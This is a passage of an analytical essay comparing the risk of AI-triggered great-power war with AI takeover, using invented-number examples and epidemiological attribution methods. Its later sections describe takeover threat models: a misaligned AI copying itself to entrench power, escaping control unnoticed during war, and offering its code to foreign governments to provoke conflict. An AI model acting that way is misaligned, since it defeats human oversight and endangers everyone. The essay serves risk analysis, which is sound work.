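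The cheaper swarm is certain to win only under the model's assumptions, though ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes it as winning every time. The number of weapons is squared when every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. If the aircraft could make the drones fight them one at a time, strength would be effectiveness times number, and the aircraft would win by 2,700 to 950.

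The example shows that AI may give an advantage to the side with more weapons, because software can control more of them than an air force could train pilots for. It doesn't show that more civilians would die, since the model covers only weapons destroying other weapons, and a battle between machines could even spare people. The danger to civilians may be indirect. If leaders facing defeat in a conventional war tend to turn to nuclear weapons, as in Keay's simulations, a great power that lost its expensive aircraft to a swarm within days might use them sooner.

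### Engineered pathogens

A contagious biological weapon could in principle kill more people than any number of drones, mainly because each infected person can infect others, so the death toll depends little on how much of the weapon is produced. RAND ranked pandemics above nuclear war as a route to extinction for the same reason.

Defense is harder to predict. AI could help a state design a pathogen, but it could also help other states detect an outbreak and develop vaccines and treatments. The attacker can prepare in secret, while the defenders start only after people fall ill. But isolation and protective equipment work against many diseases even before anyone has identified the pathogen.

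A government's strongest reason not to release a contagious pathogen is that it would probably reach its own people too. The government could try to vaccinate them first, but an unexplained mass vaccination would alert its rivals, and the pathogen might evolve to evade the vaccine. Such a weapon would also do little to help win battles or seize territory. Despite these drawbacks, the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program. A state might also build a pathogen as a deterrent and then release it by accident, especially if a war damaged its laboratories or made its scientists hurry.

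Much of the danger from AI-designed pathogens is separate from the risk of AI-triggered war. A terrorist group that released one would cause an AI catastrophe without any great power fighting another. *The Lancet*'s commission likewise classed biological weapons made with AI as malicious use and listed nuclear war separately.

### Weapons that don't yet exist

The deadliest weapon of an AI-era war could be one that nobody has created yet, or even thought of. Dockrill's *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (2026) reports that the commission left "mirror life", hypothetical organisms made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, out of its rankings because nobody has created any and it is too early to measure the danger. Leaving it out is reasonable for a ranking, but a forecast that leaves out a weapon in effect assumes it will kill nobody.

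Scientists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States destroyed two cities with fission bombs less than seven years later. A forecast of war deaths made in 1937 would probably have left out nuclear weapons, which now dominate such forecasts. If AI speeds up research, the time between a discovery and a usable weapon could shrink.

A new weapon would still face the usual limits at first. It becomes a global danger only when someone can make enough of it, unless it copies itself as a pathogen does. The United States had only a few atomic bombs in 1945, so an all-out war then would have killed far fewer people than one in the 1980s. The weapon's owner would also have to trust a device that nobody had used in war. But we can't use either limit to estimate how many people an unknown weapon might eventually kill.

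### Whether faster growth would multiply arsenals

Several of these limits depend on how much a country can produce, and AI might change that too. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. AI systems would first take over research. Robots could then build factories that made more robots, so the size of the human workforce would no longer limit industrial growth. A state could use some of the new factories to make weapons.

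An economy that grows 3 percent a year is about a third larger after ten years, while one that doubles every year is about 1,000 times as large. After ten years of doubling, a country that started out building 10 million drones a year and kept spending the same share of its economy on them could build 10 billion a year, more than one for every person alive. Matching the warheads in the 2022 model would take about seven years rather than 140.

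Growth that fast would be far beyond anything in history. Factories need metals, power and land as well as workers, and shortages of any of these could slow the growth. Rivals would probably see the buildup and might respond with defenses, weapons of their own or a preventive attack.

Growth would matter less for nuclear weapons, because industrial capacity doesn't limit their number. The world's economy is much larger than it was in 1986, but there are less than a sixth as many warheads, because governments saw little use for so many. Ten times as many warheads would also kill far fewer than ten times as many people, because there are only so many cities to destroy and, as the National Academies note, additional smoke may block little more sunlight beyond a certain thickness.

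So faster growth adds most to the danger from weapons that are now too few to kill on a global scale. But faster growth would probably also raise the risk of AI takeover, as would AI that could break nuclear deterrence, so war's share of total AI catastrophe risk might not rise.

### What past wars imply about the worst ones

Another way to estimate the worst case is to look for a pattern in the deaths from past wars. Several researchers have found that these deaths fit a power law, a rule under which very large events are rare but not nearly as rare as on a bell curve:

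*P*(*x*) ∝ *x*^(−*α*)

Here *x* is the number of deaths, and a smaller *α* means huge wars are more common. Two researchers reviewed six papers and a book on the subject and found an average *α* of 1.6. At that value, a war is still about a quarter as likely to reach a death toll ten times as high.

Estimates in *Only the Dead*, by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, imply that any given war has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming at least twice as deadly as World War II and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The reviewers assumed that a war breaks out every two years, as in the past, which gives about an 18 percent chance of a war at least twice as deadly as World War II before 2100 and about a 1.2 percent chance of one that kills 8 billion people.

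The reviewers had serious doubts about these numbers. Only two of the papers tested other curves, and both found some that fit the data. A power law with *α* below 2 also implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible in a world of about 8 billion people. The curve must bend downward somewhere, but the data can't show where. Some political scientists think it bends early, because enormous wars are hard to manage and the public turns against them. The reviewers doubted this, arguing that 19th-century technology probably limited how deadly wars could become, but that nuclear weapons, biological weapons and military AI have removed that limit.

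A critic replied that the power law exaggerates the risk. He calculated the share of the world's population who died as soldiers in war each year from 1816 to 2014. He fitted more than 100 kinds of curve to the deadliest tenth of those years, because extinction risk depends on the rarest events. A power law gave about a 0.012 percent chance of extinction per year, almost exactly what the earlier approach implied. But his preferred estimate, the median of the 100 best-fitting curves, was about 2 billion times lower.

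How well the curves fit the data can't settle the argument, because the critic found 102 curves that matched almost perfectly, and their estimates of the annual chance of extinction ranged from zero to nearly 16 percent. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who has published on the statistics of war, told him that "these calculations are fun, but they are not science." Clauset also warned that the curve can appear to bend downward by chance because the very largest wars are so few.

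Another problem with the critic's preferred estimate is that it implies only about a 1 in 29 million chance per year of a war that kills a tenth of humanity within a year. Yet the great powers already have enough weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people in a week, and possibly billions more through famine. Nearly all the deaths in the data came from wars fought without nuclear weapons, so the curve mostly describes what armies could do before they had them. The critic accepts that evidence about modern weapons could justify a higher estimate, but thinks the evidence would have to be extraordinary to show that extinction is at all likely.

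The shape of the curve matters even to someone who gives human extinction no extra weight. If total war deaths followed a power law with an *α* of 1.6 all the way up to 8 billion, about 85 percent of expected deaths would come from wars deadlier than World War II. If the curve stopped at the size of World War II, the average war would kill about a seventh as many people. Past wars don't provide enough evidence to tell which is closer to the truth, so an estimate of *H*, the average harm per war, has to rest mainly on what the weapons can do and how likely governments are to use them.

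## Whether humanity could recover from a great-power war but not from a takeover

A nuclear war that killed 5 billion people would leave about 3 billion alive. For anyone who cares about humanity's long-run future, what those survivors could rebuild matters more than the number of deaths. Comparisons of war with takeover usually assume that humanity would recover from the war but could never recover from the takeover. Both assumptions are plausible but uncertain.

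### The case that survivors would rebuild

In 2020, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied whether a collapse of civilization would lead to extinction within about a generation. By collapse she meant that nearly all of the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport and government would stop working for more than six months. She judged three cases:

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
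|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, but more severe | Fairly unlikely |

The worst war in the 2022 famine model, which kills more than 80 percent of people, falls between the first two rows.

Rodriguez's main reason for optimism is that no war would damage every place equally. A nuclear winter could end farming across much of the Northern Hemisphere while people in New Zealand still fished, ate seaweed and grew potatoes. Survivors would also have the supplies left by the dead. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimates that existing food stocks would last a week or two if half of humanity died and people shared the food equally, but could last for years if 99 percent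 died.

Many people would not know how to feed themselves after that. Rodriguez cites the Franklin expedition, whose fit and well-equipped members died in an Arctic landscape where the Inuit had lived for millennia. But between 1 and 2 billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already have the skills the explorers lacked.

She also considers a case in which 8 million people survive in 800 separate groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. The chance that all the groups die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. A few hundred survivors might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

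Rodriguez acknowledges that the result depends on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 1 percent chance that a single cause, such as a much longer winter than expected, would kill every group, the risk of extinction would be at least 1 percent, about 30 times as high as the result. Still, it is hard to think of a cause that would reach every island and coast.

Rebuilding is harder than surviving, but the survivors would not have to reinvent everything. Rodriguez points out that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most common. Far more people know that germs cause disease than can perform brain surgery. The knowledge needed to run a power grid is spread among many workers and written down in manuals. Very small populations might lose skills, as one group of Tasmanians apparently lost the ability to make fire.

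Population could recover quickly too. If 90 percent of humanity died, regaining the lost population would take about a century at 2.2 percent growth a year, the fastest global rate on record, or about 240 years at a slower rate. People may not want the large families this growth would require, though, since birth rates have fallen in most of the world.

Rodriguez guesses that regaining today's technology would take a couple of thousand years at most. Humans survived as hunter-gatherers for at least 100,000 years, which suggests that natural disasters rarely threaten the whole species. If such disasters caused extinction once every 100,000 years on average, the risk over 2,000 years would be about 2 percent.

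Past disasters also give some hope of recovery. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in a few years, and European civilization survived. The atomic bomb killed about a third of Hiroshima's population and destroyed or burned 90 percent of its buildings. Rodriguez tells Wiblin and Harris that trains were running again by about the second day and the water pumps within a few days.

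In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill similarly concludes that humanity would probably recover even if 99 percent of people died, though recovery could take centuries.

### Reasons to doubt a full recovery

Hiroshima's rapid recovery depended on help from areas the bomb had not damaged. After World War II, the United States spent $150 billion in today's money on rebuilding western Europe. 80,000 Hours estimates that rebuilding after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer intact economies to pay for it.

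The whole world has never collapsed at once, so the historical record can't show how societies would recover without intact neighbors. P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* describes a collection of studies on the fall of particular civilizations, which find many of the same weaknesses in modern societies. But other societies survived each of those collapses.

Even countries that escape the bombs might collapse. In *The Precipice*, Ord singled out New Zealand as a country that should come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* agrees that attackers would probably ignore it and that it could still grow food, but argues that the shock of a global nuclear war might cause enough emotional, social and political turmoil to make the country collapse anyway, perhaps years later.

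Survivors might also run short of fuel. The first industrial economies relied on coal that was easy to reach, and people have since burned much of it. MacAskill warns that without such coal, a global population of 80 million would find it very hard to industrialize again. Charcoal might replace some of the coal, but it's unclear how much.

Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilization, expects survivors to take a different path from their ancestors. In 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), he says that people who already know an invention works could skip centuries of trial and error. The fuel problem is also smaller after a war that leaves billions alive, because they would probably still have some dams, mines and machines.

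Another war is a more serious worry, because states that survived the first one might still have nuclear weapons and would have new reasons to hate and fear each other. Rodriguez's study covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from a collapse, so it leaves out a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, and a recovery that ends in a permanent dictatorship. The low natural risk of extinction does not help us estimate these dangers, because hunter-gatherers did not have modern weapons.

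Humanity could also regain all its technology after a great-power war and still have a worse future, because its politics might be worse. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that a catastrophe could destroy existing democracies, and that democracy is more common today than we should expect if history ran again. He also expects culture to be less cooperative and less trusting afterward.

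OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, challenges this with a scenario similar to the one discussed here, in which a state losing the race to superintelligence starts a war and the resulting nuclear winter reduces the world's population to less than a billion. The places likely to fare best include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America, which are unusually democratic. Communities that cooperate may also outlast those that loot. And if open political institutions help economies grow, democracies may be the first to industrialize again.

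OscarD doesn't claim much certainty. A quick count of 74 historical civilizations, compiled by an AI model, found only about four independent origins of democracy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* likewise suggests only that a fairly humane culture may emerge again as a civilization matures.

Humanity would therefore probably rebuild its population, cities and machines, even after a very bad war. We can do little more than guess whether the rebuilt society's values would be better or worse than today's. Those values could matter a great deal if that society then developed AGI, because even a briefly cruel or fearful society might build its attitudes into systems that outlasted it.

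### Why a takeover might be permanent

Human rulers eventually lose power because they die, rivals defeat them, or their soldiers stop obeying. A ruling AI might avoid all of this by copying itself, using the copies as its police and army, and checking that each copy kept the same goals. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that advanced AI could bring several new ways to make power and values last, possibly in quick succession. It puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at more than one in three.

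It would still be hard for a regime to last forever. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has an even chance of surviving for about 69 years. Its annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million for it to have an even chance of surviving a million years. No institution has ever been that reliable, but none could copy itself, which might make an AI regime more durable.

Humanity could recover from an AI takeover only if some people survived it. Survivors might regain control if the AI had seized power while it still needed human workers to run its power plants and chip factories. They might also have help from other AI systems. A reader of the Forethought essay asked whether values would still persist if several AI institutions with conflicting values had to share the world. Conflict among them might give people a chance to regain control, or it might only replace one AI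 ruler with another.

Some takeover attempts would fail. MacAskill lists failed takeovers among the disasters that could kill billions of people without causing extinction, and humanity might recover from one much as it would from a war. Under the definition used here, an attempt counts as a takeover only if the AI keeps control, so takeovers are permanent partly by definition. Anyone who estimates the chance of a takeover should either leave out cases in which people would eventually win or stop treating every case as a total loss.

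Humanity might also lose control and still have a good life. MacAskill suggests that an AI that cared somewhat about people might take over without violence, leave them a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth, and keep the resources beyond the solar system for itself. This could happen only if the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would have no use for people is wrong, or at least exaggerated. A little concern might be enough, because such an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth.

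In that case, the size of the loss would depend on what one values. Someone who mainly wants people to live well on Earth might think it was small. But the sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and there are billions of other stars. For someone who hopes civilization will spread among them, nearly all the value at stake would depend on what the AI did there. It might create nothing of value, cause enormous suffering, or build an AI civilization that was strange to us but good.

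### When a war's winner never loses power

A war could permanently ruin the future even if billions of people survived. 80,000 Hours warns that a victorious authoritarian state might use digital surveillance to entrench its power across the world. A dictator normally needs people to work, fight and inform on their neighbors, and those people can refuse. If obedient AI systems did all of this instead, a revolt might never get started.

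A democratic winner wouldn't necessarily be safe. MacAskill thinks even democratic countries could become autocratic once they no longer needed human labor for their economies or armed forces. In these cases the AI does what its rulers want, so the result isn't an AI takeover. If a war over AI led to that result, the loss counts toward the risk from war.

Martin rated permanent totalitarian rule as less plausible than war, partly because totalitarian states are rare, but described the ratings as first impressions. In 2022, an analyst of great-power conflict estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a great-power war would lead to permanent totalitarian rule. The analyst multiplied a 1 percent chance that the war would lead to totalitarian rule over the whole world by a 1 percent chance that such rule would be secure enough to last forever.

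Advanced AI would change the second of those numbers most. If it were 50 percent, the result would be 1 in 200. The first number may also be too low for a war over AGI, since the winner might gain the kind of lead needed for world domination. There is little evidence for either number.

The deadliest wars may be the least likely to end in permanent rule, because a state that had lost its cities, power grid and chip factories would struggle to feed its own people, let alone govern the rest of the world. A state that won quickly because its AI had disarmed its rival would still have its industry. Such a war might kill comparatively few people, so it would look minor in an estimate based on death tolls.

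### How much of the future a war would have to destroy

These possibilities make it hard to say how much of humanity's future an AI-triggered war would destroy. It's easier to ask how much it would *have* to destroy to be as bad as takeover. Let *q* be the chance of an AI-triggered war, *L* the average share of the future's value that such a war destroys, and *T* the chance of a takeover. If a takeover destroys everything of value, the two risks are equal when:

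*q* × *L* = *T*

The table is only an illustration. It assumes a 5 percent chance of an AI-triggered war.

| Chance of takeover | Average share of the future a war must destroy to match it |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 200%, which is impossible |

In the last row, war has a 5 percent chance and takeover a 10 percent chance. Even if humanity could never recover from a war, the expected loss from war would be only half that from takeover.

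Earlier examples assumed that one AI-triggered war in a hundred permanently ends humanity's prospects and the rest do no lasting harm. That makes *L* 1 percent, enough to match only a 0.05 percent chance of takeover. But a war could also leave the future somewhat worse without ruining it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI-triggered wars turn out as follows:

- In 1 percent of them, civilization never recovers, which adds 1 percentage point to *L*.
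- In 2 percent, the winner rules forever and nothing of value remains, which adds 2 points.
- In the other 97 percent, humanity recovers but its future is 5 percent worse, which adds almost 5 points.

The average loss is then about 8 percent, which would match a 0.4 percent chance of takeover. More than half of it comes from wars that humanity recovers from. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the future need not be either extremely good or nearly worthless, so people who care about it shouldn't focus only on existential catastrophes. If that is right, modest but lasting damage could be the largest part of the loss from war. This damage is the hardest part to estimate, and it could be close to zero if OscarD is right that values might recover fully.

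Reaching 20 percent would be much harder, because one AI-triggered war in five would have to ruin the future completely, or the average war would have to make it permanently a fifth worse. The evidence on recovery gives little support for either, except perhaps for wars that give one government control of superintelligence.

War makes up a larger share of the risk if a takeover would destroy only part of the future's value. If the average takeover destroyed half of that value, a war would need to destroy only 10 percent to match a 1 percent chance of takeover. A war that destroyed everything could match a 10 percent chance.

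Recovery matters much less to someone who counts deaths in this century. It could save some survivors from hunger and disease, but the count is the same whether civilization returns in 200 years or never. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit guessed that most people, unlike him, would think the first 99 percent of deaths in his imagined war mattered more than the last 1 percent. Open Philanthropy works on catastrophes that would kill a large part of humanity as well as on extinction.

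The same arithmetic works for deaths. If a takeover has a 1 percent chance of happening and would kill all 8 billion people, a war with a 5 percent chance of happening causes as many expected deaths if it kills 20 percent of humanity on average, or 1.6 billion people. That is not far above the average of 1.35 billion in the earlier example in which every all-out nuclear war causes severe famine. A great-power war could therefore kill close to a fifth of humanity on average while destroying far less than a fifth of its future.

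## How to count a catastrophe that has both war and misaligned AI among its causes

If a war gave a misaligned AI a chance to take over, the catastrophe would have two causes. War's share of the total risk therefore depends on how likely a war is to lead to a takeover, and on the rule for dividing responsibility between the two causes.

### How war could lead to a takeover

A government that is at war or expects one may feel it has no time for alignment research and testing. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of their AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse.

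Hostile governments are also unlikely to share what they know about which systems are safe. If each decides alone, the least cautious one determines the outcome, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five projects could each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent.

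Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that competing hard could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead this way. Doing so would be even harder in wartime, when a pause for safety work might get soldiers killed.

The threat of war may be enough to weaken testing. In a January memo on its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, said it wants the newest AI models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that aren't set by law, and the department lists testing and certification among the barriers. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In a speech reported in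 Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks."

The memo doesn't define "imperfect alignment", which may refer to models that follow instructions unreliably rather than ones that seek power. The models would already be public, so their developers would have had a chance to test them. But the great powers were not at war with each other when the department adopted this policy, and such a war would add to the pressure.

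Even an army in no hurry to deploy AI would find it hard to test in peacetime. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) explains that if developers keep tuning a system for one narrow setting, it can do well in tests and badly elsewhere. The system is already armed when it gets its most realistic test, in combat.

War also gives commanders reasons to trust AI with more power. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that governments worn down by a long conflict may use AI to replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. A misaligned system in such a role would have access to secret information and might be able to issue orders. If it could also act without human approval, its misbehavior might go unnoticed for longer. The Department of War already plans to experiment with AI agents that support commanders in tasks from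 planning campaigns to striking targets.

An AI escaping control would be harder to catch during a war. If a group of drones ignored an order, for example, their operators might blame enemy hackers. Kempkey and colleagues add that even when people realize the AI is the problem, there may be nobody with the access or authority to shut it down in a combat zone.

Finally, war would probably end cooperation on AI between the states fighting it. An international ban on superintelligence depends on monitoring that enemies would be unlikely to allow. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements failed, because it would make whoever deployed superintelligence first more likely to know how to align it. Countries at war would have little reason to share that research.

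There is little evidence about how strong any of these effects would be. Kempkey and colleagues call loss of control the most speculative part of their work and don't try to estimate it. They study smaller wars, and their argument applies only if the combatants have very capable AI. The United States and China already have the world's leading AI companies, so the argument is stronger for a war between them. But Kempkey and colleagues also note that war could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a failure in battle can be disastrous. And if alignment turns out to barely slow development or reduce performance, even a government in a hurry will have no reason to skip it.

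### How war could delay AI, and how AI could start a war

A war could also make a takeover less likely, at least for a while. If the war destroyed chip factories in Taiwan and so delayed superintelligence, researchers might use the time to make progress on alignment. A terrible war, or a narrow escape from one, might also persuade governments to cooperate. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests.

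But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so losing a few factories would only delay it. The delay would also do little good if the survivors spent it preparing for the next war.

A misaligned AI could also help start the war. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A rival that discovered such an offer would have a strong motive for preventive war. The AI might benefit from the conflict without taking part, since the people most able to shut it down would be busy fighting each other. If the war ended without a takeover, a list of final causes would include only a war between states.

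### One example with several answers

The following example uses invented numbers. There is a 5 percent chance of an AI-triggered war. In 2 percent of such wars, the war itself causes an existential catastrophe, and in another 14 percent, a takeover follows. If there is no war, the chance of a takeover is 8 percent.

| Path to catastrophe | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| War alone | 5% × 2% | 0.1% |
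| War followed by takeover | 5% × 14% | 0.7% |
| Takeover without war | 95% × 8% | 7.6% |
| Total | | 8.4% |

If we classify each catastrophe by its final cause, as one survey of researchers did, war is responsible only for the top row:

0.1 ÷ 8.4 = 1.2 percent

If we instead count every catastrophe that has a war somewhere on the path to it, war's share is eight times as large:

(0.1 + 0.7) ÷ 8.4 = 9.5 percent

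This second figure overstates war's contribution. The chance of existential catastrophe is 16 percent with a war and 8 percent without one, so half of the catastrophes that follow a war would have happened anyway.

We can correct for this by asking how much the risk would fall if there were no war, which is how Ord measures a risk factor. The total would then be 8 percent, the chance of a takeover without war. War's share is therefore:

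(8.4 − 8.0) ÷ 8.4 = 4.8 percent

We can do the same for misaligned AI. Without it, the only remaining risk would be the 0.1 percent from war alone, so its share is:

(8.4 − 0.1) ÷ 8.4 = 98.8 percent

The two shares add up to 103.6 percent because takeovers that happen only because of a war count toward both. War has a 5 percent chance of happening and raises the chance of a takeover by 6 percentage points, from 8 to 14 percent. These takeovers therefore contribute 0.3 percentage points of risk, which is 3.6 percent of the total.

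### The same problem in epidemiology

Public health researchers have long dealt with shares that add up to more than 100 percent. They call the share of a disease that would disappear without a risk factor its attributable fraction. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, give the standard formula for a factor that people either have or don't have:

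Attributable fraction = *P* × (*RR* − 1) ÷ (*P* × (*RR* − 1) + 1)

Here *P* is the share of people who have the factor, and *RR*, the relative risk, is how many times as likely they are to get the disease as people without the factor. In the example, the factor is war, which is present in 5 percent of possible futures. Existential catastrophe is twice as likely in those futures as in the others, so *RR* is 2. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or 4.8 percent, the same result as removing war from the example.

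Plass and colleagues list 11 risk factors for ischemic heart disease in the European Union in 2019. Poor diet and high blood pressure each account for 56 percent of the healthy years of life lost to the disease, high LDL cholesterol for 48 percent and tobacco for 27 percent. The shares for all 11 factors add up to 269 percent.

These figures can all be correct and still total more than 100 percent. A smoker with a poor diet and high blood pressure might have avoided a heart attack if he had not had any one of the three risk factors, so the same heart attack counts toward all three. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a study of smoking in Canada, points out that such overlaps also create opportunities for prevention, because the same case can be prevented in more than one way.

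The overlap between war and misaligned AI is much smaller in the example, mainly because war is unlikely. If the chance of war were 50 percent instead of 5, the two shares would add up to 125 percent.

### Dividing the overlap

We can get shares that add up to 100 percent by removing the causes one at a time. If we remove war first, the risk falls from 8.4 to 8.0 percent, and removing misaligned AI then eliminates the rest. If we remove misaligned AI first, the risk falls to 0.1 percent, and removing war eliminates that. War's share of the total is therefore 4.8 percent if we remove it first and 1.2 percent if we remove it second.

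The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, is the average of a factor's contribution over every possible order. With only two causes, there are two orders to average:

- war: (0.4 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.25 percentage points, or 3.0 percent of the total
- misaligned AI: (8.0 + 8.3) ÷ 2 = 8.15 percentage points, or 97.0 percent of the total

The result is the same as giving each cause the risk it would create alone and dividing the overlap equally. War gets its own 0.1 points plus half of the 0.3 points that depend on both.

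*Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) uses the same kind of average to divide the risk of stroke among ten factors. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so the paper averages over a random sample of them. It also notes that removing one factor can change another, as when a better diet lowers blood pressure. A calculation that ignores these effects can give biased results for a particular order.

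Another option is to choose a single order. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the total according to the sequence in which the causes act. That would suit a world in which wars lead to takeovers but misaligned AI never starts wars. If each can cause the other, no single order is obviously right, which is a reason to use the average.

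We could also leave the overlap undivided. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* starts with five risk factors for esophageal cancer whose shares add up to 115.8 percent. It then assigns about 42 percent of deaths to single factors, 33 percent to combinations of factors and 25 percent to other causes. In the war example, war alone would get 1.2 percent, misaligned AI alone 95.2 percent, and the two together 3.6 percent. These three figures are less convenient than a single share for war, but they show how much of the risk depends on both causes.

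### What it would mean to remove war

A removal test compares the world with an imaginary one, so the result depends on what we imagine. Plass and colleagues explain that the right comparison for smoking is no smoking, but nobody can have a blood pressure of zero, so researchers compare high blood pressure with a healthy level. Similarly, in a world without great-power war, the powers might be friendly, or they might still be bitter rivals who happened never to fight.

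The example assumed that the great powers would still be rivals. The 8 percent chance of a takeover without war therefore includes any risk from the racing, secrecy and weaker testing that the fear of war causes. Suppose that chance would be only 6 percent if they didn't expect to fight each other. Removing both war and the fear of it would then reduce the total from 8.4 to 6 percent, so their combined share would be 29 percent, six times the share of war alone. Most of the reduction would come from better relations in futures that would have been peaceful anyway.

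Some of that 29 percent may not belong to AI-triggered war, because governments may also fear a war over territory that has nothing to do with AI. Such a war could also lead to a takeover, which would count as an AI catastrophe but not as part of the share from AI-triggered war.

The answer also changes if war delays AI. Suppose a war reduces the chance of a takeover from 8 to 4 percent instead of raising it to 14 percent. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.2 + 7.6, or 7.9 percent, which is lower than the 8 percent without war, so war's share by removal is −1.3 percent. Negative shares also occur in epidemiology. In the table by Plass and colleagues, alcohol has an estimated attributable fraction of −2 percent for heart disease, which implies a slight protective effect.

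The other rules would not show that war had lowered the risk. War would still be the final cause of 1.3 percent of existential catastrophes and would come before 3.8 percent of them. Its Shapley value would be zero, because the 0.1 points it adds on its own would cancel the 0.1 points it removes when misaligned AI is also present. With these numbers, war increases existential risk only if the chance of a takeover after a war is more than 6 percent.

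### Counting deaths instead

War matters more if we count deaths. Return to the original example, in which war makes a takeover more likely, and suppose that a war kills 1 billion people on average and a takeover kills all 8 billion. The expected deaths are:

- war: 5% × 1 billion = 50 million
- takeover: 8.3% × 8 billion = 664 million

War's share is 50 million out of 714 million, or about 7 percent. The total counts war deaths twice when a takeover follows the war. Correcting for that reduces the total to 707 million and barely changes war's share.

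The removal test gives a higher figure. Without war, there would be an 8 percent chance of losing 8 billion people, or 640 million expected deaths. Preventing war would therefore save 67 million lives on average, 9.5 percent of the total. That includes people who would have died in the war itself or in a takeover that the war made possible.

Even if a war halved the chance of a takeover by delaying AI, removing the risk of war would still save about 32 million lives on average. So a delay that slightly reduces existential risk is a poor reason to welcome a war, unless one cares very little about the people alive now.

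### Which rule answers which question

| Question | Rule | War's share of existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| What will the final disaster be? | Final cause | 1.2% |
| How often will a war come before the catastrophe? | Every path through war | 9.5% |
| How much would preventing war reduce the risk? | Removal | 4.8% |
| How should we divide responsibility between the causes? | Shapley value | 3.0% |

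The first two rules are for prediction. People preparing for the catastrophe need to know what form it will take, and people looking for warning signs need to know whether a war is likely to come first. Neither rule shows what would have happened without the war.

Blame is harder to settle with arithmetic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats geopolitical risk and loss of control as separate categories, but notes that when several parties interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to one of them. The Shapley value avoids double counting, but dividing the overlap equally is only a convention, and the result depends on which causes are listed. If the catastrophes that make up the 0.3 points also required a third cause, such as a decision to skip safety tests, each cause would get a third of those points and war's share would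 fall from 3.0 to 2.4 percent. People also care about intentions, and may blame a government that started a war more than one that defended itself.

Removal is the most useful rule for anyone deciding whether to work on preventing war, but few policies can rule out war completely. Plass and colleagues distinguish between estimating the harm from a risk factor and estimating the effects of a realistic policy. A policy that reduced the chance of war from 5 to 4 percent would lower existential risk by 0.08 percentage points. Reducing the chance of a takeover by about 1 percent of its current level would lower existential risk by the same amount, so the better investment is whichever would cost less.

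The value of preventing war also depends on progress in alignment. If researchers solved alignment completely, preventing war would reduce existential risk by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.4, though it would still save 50 million lives on average.

Some policies would reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI raised the chance of war from 5 to 6 percent but slowed the race enough to reduce the chance of a takeover without war from 8 to 7 percent. If nothing else changed, total existential risk would fall from 8.4 to about 7.5 percent. If the chance of a takeover fell only to 7.95 percent, the total would rise slightly. War's current share of the risk doesn't indicate how a policy would change the chance of a takeover, so a government choosing between such policies would have to estimate the total risk under each one.

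## What the published estimates say, and why security analysts and alignment researchers differ

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) seems to be the only published survey that asked researchers directly how much of the existential risk from AI comes from war. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent it in August 2020 to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, many of them at organizations such as MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 75 responded. The responses predate both ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

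### The 2020 survey

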